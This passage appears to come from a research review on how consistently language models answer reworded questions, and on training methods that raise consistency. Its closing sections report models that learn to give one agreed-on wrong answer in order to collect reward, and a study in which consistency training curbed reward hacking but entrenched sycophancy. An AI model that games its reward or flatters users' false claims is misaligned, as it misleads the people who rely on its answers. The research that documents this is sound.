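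GPT-4.1 had conflicting labels in 21% of paraphrase sets, the lowest rate of any model, and Qwen-3 4B had them in 47%, the highest. These figures may be too low. The paper also reports conflict rates separately for questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording and for those it did not. Combined, these rates come to about 30% for GPT-4.1 and 60% for Qwen-3 4B, but they should match the first figures because the paper defines both in the same way. The higher figures fit better with *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, where the median model answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly for 55% of TruthfulQA questions.

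A single differing label puts a whole set of wordings in conflict, so the conflict rate tends to rise with the number of wordings. The chance that two randomly chosen wordings get different labels was 10% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for Qwen-3 4B. This measure is closer to the pairwise score that Raj and colleagues used.

Models that are more accurate on TruthfulQA also tend to have fewer conflicting labels. Across the 13 models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and consistency is about 0.9, whichever set of conflict rates is used. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right can't have many conflicting labels.

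The relationship between consistency and accuracy can disappear on other questions. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, LLaMA-3.1 8B declined to answer 96% of the questions and was right only 0.9% of the time, yet its labels conflicted in just 4% of paraphrase sets. GPT-4.1 was right 38% of the time, but its labels conflicted in 30% of the sets.

Faghih and colleagues give conflict rates for right and wrong answers, so a user can work out whether to trust a consistent answer to a particular question. A comparison of models doesn't show this. The table shows how often a model's answer to the original wording was correct overall, when the labels for all wordings agreed, and when they conflicted.

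| Model | Correct overall (%) | Correct when labels agreed (%) | Correct when labels conflicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 84 | 57 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65 | 68 | 59 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 47 | 53 | 40 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 36 | 41 | 32 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 29 | 26 | 32 |

Agreement is a useful sign of accuracy for GPT-4.1 but a slight sign of error for LLaMA-3 8B. It is associated with correct answers in all nine models with an accuracy of at least 36%, and with wrong or missing answers in all four with an accuracy of 31% or less. When a model is usually wrong, most of the answers it repeats will be wrong too, especially on a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

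This offers a simple explanation for the slightly negative correlations in 2022, since OPT-2.7B was a weak model, and suggests that the result should not be applied to stronger models. The table probably understates the value of agreement, because it counts a model that declined to answer every wording of a question as agreeing but not correct, and no user would mistake a refusal for a right answer. On the other hand, wrong answers can share a label but differ in meaning.

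Earlier work had already found, for instance, that BERT-large was more consistent on facts it could retrieve. *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023) combined consistency with other signals to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly, without using reference answers. The predictions clearly beat the baselines on five models. Using consistency as one signal among several is more realistic than treating it as a substitute for accuracy.

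### Right every time, or right at least once

Faghih and colleagues also calculated the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. GPT-4.1 answered 76% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording but only 59% in every wording. For Qwen-3 4B, the figures were 36% and 17%. The errors were concentrated on certain questions. If GPT-4.1 had the same 74% chance of success on every wording of every question, it would get all eight wordings right only 9% of the time, rather than 59%.

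The share of questions answered correctly at least once exceeded ordinary accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points. Faghih and colleagues attribute the gap to knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve, arguing that a correct free-text answer is unlikely to be a lucky guess. That argument is convincing for a question about the capital of France, but less so for many TruthfulQA questions, where "nothing happens" is often right and easy to guess. Additional wordings also give a model more chances to answer correctly.

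*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* fixes the number of wordings at five to make comparisons fair. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy across wordings, but LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 percentage points more likely to get all five wordings right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right. LLaMA-3 8B would therefore be better for a user who must rely on every answer, and LLaMA-3.1 8B would be better for one who can check answers and try again.

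The best models of late 2026 still sometimes fail to repeat a success, even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts with text or images, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions of a task, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

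This is a stricter test than rewording. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the prompts come in groups of four, and that the variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would answer all four prompts in a group correctly only 89% of the time, so much of the gap could arise without particular sensitivity to wording. Kelly and colleagues also selected their starting prompts from tasks that at least one of five models had failed in testing, which makes failures more common than in a random selection of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

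## Can models be made more consistent, and do their answers improve?

Researchers have tried to make models more consistent by changing the prompts and by training the models further. A model that gave the same answer to every question would score perfectly on consistency, so a gain in consistency is useful only if the answers stay at least as accurate and informative.

### Choosing from a shared list of answers

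In their 2023 study, Raj and colleagues proposed a prompting method called Ask-to-Choose, which works as follows:

1. An auxiliary model rewrites the question in four ways: with synonyms, different word forms, a different sentence structure or different conjunctions.
2. The model under test answers each version and shortens its answers to a few words.
3. For each version, the model sees the collected answers as numbered options, followed by "Don't know the correct answer", and chooses the one that seems most correct.

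The chosen options become the final answers. The table shows percentages before and after Ask-to-Choose for five of the eight models.

| Model | Paraphrase score | ROUGE-1 overlap between answers | Accuracy, ROUGE-1 | Accuracy, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 53.9 → 88.9 | 15.6 → 81.3 | 42.1 → 41.0 | 43.9 → 45.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 43.6 → 77.5 | 4.0 → 32.2 | 27.9 → 28.1 | 38.0 → 40.7 |
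| Llama 2 13B | 20.7 → 18.0 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 43.2 → 40.6 | 46.9 → 60.8 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 38.5 → 15.6 | 9.5 → 4.4 | 40.1 → 44.2 | 43.1 → 63.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 24.4 → 9.2 | 2.4 → 3.6 | 37.8 → 40.1 | 42.6 → 50.0 |

Only text-davinci-003 and Flan-T5 XL, which were trained to follow instructions, became clearly more consistent. Other models could fail to choose an answer. When asked for the spiciest part of a chili pepper, Llama 2 13B wrote a few sentences about capsaicinoids instead of choosing one of the options.

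Raj and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 47% and consistency gains of up to sevenfold. The 47% is StableVicuna's rise in BLEURT accuracy, but that model's paraphrase score fell by more than half. The sevenfold gain is Flan-T5 XL's rise in ROUGE-1 overlap, from 4.0 to 32.2. They call lexical measures "not faithful yardsticks" of semantic consistency, and Flan-T5 XL's paraphrase score did not double.

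Word overlap was bound to rise for any model that followed the instructions, because the model copies an option from the list instead of writing its own answer, and choosing the same option twice produces identical text. Overlap would rise even if the original answers already agreed in meaning. Guessing also raises overlap, since a model choosing at random among three different answers and "don't know" would match itself a quarter of the time. The semantic scores may also rise, because a paraphrase detector that misses some differently worded matches is unlikely to miss two identical texts.

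Ask-to-Choose barely changed the accuracy of text-davinci-003. The model could choose only from its own earlier answers, which doesn't help when all of them are wrong. Its paraphrase score rose from 60.4% to 89.9% among accurate answers and from 53.9% to 88.9% among all answers. Wrong answers had become almost as consistent as right ones, so agreement between two answers was a weaker sign that they were true.

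A model could also get a high consistency score by choosing the "don't know" option for every wording of a question. The published scores do not separate such replies from real answers.

### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Ask-to-Choose needs six model calls per question. Chain of Guidance, published by Raj and colleagues in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, uses nearly the same three steps to create training data, so that a smaller model can learn to answer consistently on its own. GPT-4 performs these steps, and the list of options includes the correct answer from the original dataset. This makes uniformly wrong answers less likely, but it requires an answer key.

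The paper also tests Chain of Guidance as a prompting method, but some of the results repeat those in the 2023 paper and so do not independently confirm them. The entailment and paraphrase scores for Flan-T5 XL and text-davinci-003, before and after Chain of Guidance, are identical. So are the correlations with human judgement, although the one for word overlap is now listed under ROUGE-L, a related measure, instead of ROUGE-1. The other seven models also became more consistent, with GPT-4's entailment score rising from 48.2% to 90.0%.

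For the training experiments, Raj and colleagues trained on 90% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested on the remaining 10%, about 82 questions. They compared full fine-tuning, which further trains all of a model's weights, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tuning, which leaves those weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The table gives entailment scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

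| Training | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.216 |
| LoRA | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| LoRA with Chain of Guidance | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.388 | 0.501 |
| Full fine-tuning with Chain of Guidance | 0.421 | 0.531 |

Most of the largest gains came from ordinary full fine-tuning. Llama 2's score rose by 0.203, of which 0.170 came from fine-tuning and 0.033 from Chain of Guidance. Chain of Guidance added a small but steady 0.030 to 0.034 in all four comparisons. This gain also depended on using GPT-4 to produce the training data. When Llama 3 8B produced the data instead, its score after LoRA training was 0.225, slightly below the 0.236 for LoRA alone.

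People then labelled Llama 2's answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy was 0.499 for the original model, 0.523 after LoRA and 0.531 after LoRA with Chain of Guidance. The share of pairs with both answers correct was 0.326, 0.325 and 0.347, respectively. The answers did not get worse and may have improved slightly, but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance.

Fine-tuning significantly reduced performance on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning affected other abilities more than LoRA did. Raj and colleagues recommend pairing their method with LoRA, although LoRA gave much smaller gains in consistency.

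The method barely improved consistency on adversarial versions of the TruthfulQA questions. Llama 3's entailment score was 0.375 before training and 0.371 after LoRA with Chain of Guidance, while its paraphrase score rose from 0.502 to 0.516. On ELI5, a dataset of questions that call for long explanations, entailment rose only from 0.084 to 0.134, partly because the metric gave low scores to long answers that meant essentially the same thing.

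Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used a different kind of training example for multiple-choice questions. The model learns to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option is still right before it answers. Choi measured consistency by how much accuracy varied between three wordings of each question, with the options in eight different orders:

$$\mathrm{XParaCon} = -\log_2 \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i \right)$$

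Here $N$ is the number of questions and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings of question $i$. A higher score means more consistency. If a model gets every wording of a question wrong, $\sigma_i$ is 0, the best possible value, which can raise the scores of weak models. Before training, Mistral 7B answered only 34.4% of the mathematics questions correctly but scored 2.73 for consistency, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 73.8% correctly and scored 1.92.

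On general knowledge, all three models that Choi trained became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, only Qwen3 4B improved in both. Llama became more consistent (2.32) but less accurate (68.5%), while Mistral became more accurate (40.5%) but less consistent (2.62).

Two features of the design make the gains hard to interpret. Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had been inconsistent, which artificially lowered that model's starting score. Choi also prompted only the trained models to paraphrase the question first, so the prompt may explain part of the improvement.

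### Training without an answer key

Correct answers are often unavailable, so some researchers train models only on agreement between their own answers. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flip-Flop Consistency* for classification tasks, in which a model chooses from a fixed set of labels. They gave the model each example in 4 to 15 wordings, treated the label it chose for more than half of them as correct, and skipped examples without a majority. Training then made that label more probable for every wording, and pulled dissenting or less confident predictions towards the most confident majority predictions.

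Simple algebra shows when this should help. Suppose each question has two options and a model answers a share $a$ of its wordings correctly. Training that worked perfectly would raise $a$ to 1 wherever it was above one half and reduce it to 0 wherever it was below. Accuracy would change as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[a] \;\longrightarrow\; \Pr\left(a > \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $a$ is 0.7 for 60% of the questions and 0.3 for the rest, accuracy rises from 54% to 60%. If the proportions are reversed, accuracy falls from 46% to 40%. The model becomes perfectly consistent in both cases.

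Qwen2.5 3B's agreement between wordings rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points across 11 datasets, and its F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, rose by 8.9 points. On StoryCloze, where the model chooses the right ending for a story, agreement rose from 85% to 97% and F1 from 85% to 96%. But on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11% to 10%. F1 barely changed or fell on WiC and two other datasets, where the majority labels were least reliable.

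Hejabi and colleagues warn that high agreement can come from a model that predicts one label for everything, so they also report F1. They checked the model's internal representations on four datasets and found that examples with different correct labels remained distinct after training.

Free-text answers have no fixed labels to count, so a majority vote is harder to define. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, instead rewards each answer for resembling the answers to other wordings. In a retrieval-augmented system, a language model answers with the help of documents found by a search, so rewording a question can change both the documents and the answer. The researchers' method, Con-RAG, uses reinforcement learning, which makes answers with higher rewards more probable. If a question has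 $n$ wordings and the model writes $g$ answers to each, the reward for answer $j$ to wording $i$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} s(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the answer and $s$ is its similarity to another answer, usually measured with BLEU. This is the pairwise consistency score applied to one answer at a time. A model could maximise it by giving the same reply to every question. For short answers, the researchers add an equally weighted reward for matching the correct answer. For long answers, they use no answer key and rely on a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

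With the answer key, Llama 3.1 8B became both more accurate and more consistent. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the share of responses containing the right answer rose from 74% to 83%, and consistency, as judged by another language model, rose from 77.8% to 91.3%. Without the key, consistency on ELI5 rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and judged accuracy from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

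The researchers also argue that rewarding agreement alone can make a model more accurate, because correct answers recur across different wordings of a question more often than invented ones. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B this way on TriviaQA, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 42.0% to 51.5%. But the share of responses containing the correct answer rose only from 58.0% to 59.0%, so most of the apparent gain seems to come from tidier formatting. Adding the accuracy reward raised that share to 68.0%.

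Con-RAG's gains do not depend entirely on copied wording. When the researchers replaced BLEU with BERTScore on Natural Questions, word overlap between answers fell from 22.8% to 18.5%, but judged consistency stayed about the same. They also checked for generic answers by training the system on one long-answer dataset and testing it on the other. Consistency still improved over the untrained system, while accuracy was unchanged on ELI5 and four points lower on Natural Questions. The system therefore probably did not learn a stock answer that suits only one dataset. The test is weaker evidence that the answers are not vague, because a vague answer can be factually correct on any dataset.

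The same paper tested Chain of Guidance as a competing method. On ELI5, the method reduced both consistency, from 62.8% to 45.7%, and judged accuracy, from 74% to 55.3%. The researchers had adapted it to a retrieval system and tested it on long answers, which it was already known to handle poorly, so the result is weak evidence about its performance on short ones.

### When agreement is the only goal

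Training a model only for consistency can make it less accurate. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. For the same chest X-ray, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?" When they trained it only to give matching answers to paraphrases, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

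They then added a term to the training objective that penalised wrong answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The first term is 0 whenever the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" don't change between the two wordings, whatever those probabilities are. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is low only if the model favours the right answer. With both terms, the share of answers that flipped between wordings fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of about three questions.

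Models trained to agree with themselves when a prompt is repeated can learn to give consistent but wrong answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model rewarded for matching its own majority answer eventually gave almost the same final answer regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated the mass of sugar in a solution as 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's attempts at each problem agreed.

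Encouraging a model to keep its answers varied during training does not correct a wrong majority answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if the encouragement applies equally to all answers, it leaves their ranking by probability unchanged. The correct answer may remain possible, but it cannot become more likely than a wrong answer that began with a higher probability.

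Consistency training can also reinforce bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to 108 models trained to misbehave. The methods enforced agreement across, for example, answer formats, sampling procedures, or prompts with and without a misleading cue. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, but made sycophancy worse. A sycophantic model might confirm a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of training runs.

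Africa and Mani expected training to strengthen behaviour that stays the same under variation and weaken behaviour that does not. Their results broadly fit this expectation, but consistency was not the only cause of the changes. Much of the reduction in other kinds of misbehaviour also appeared when they trained each model on its own outputs without selecting for agreement.
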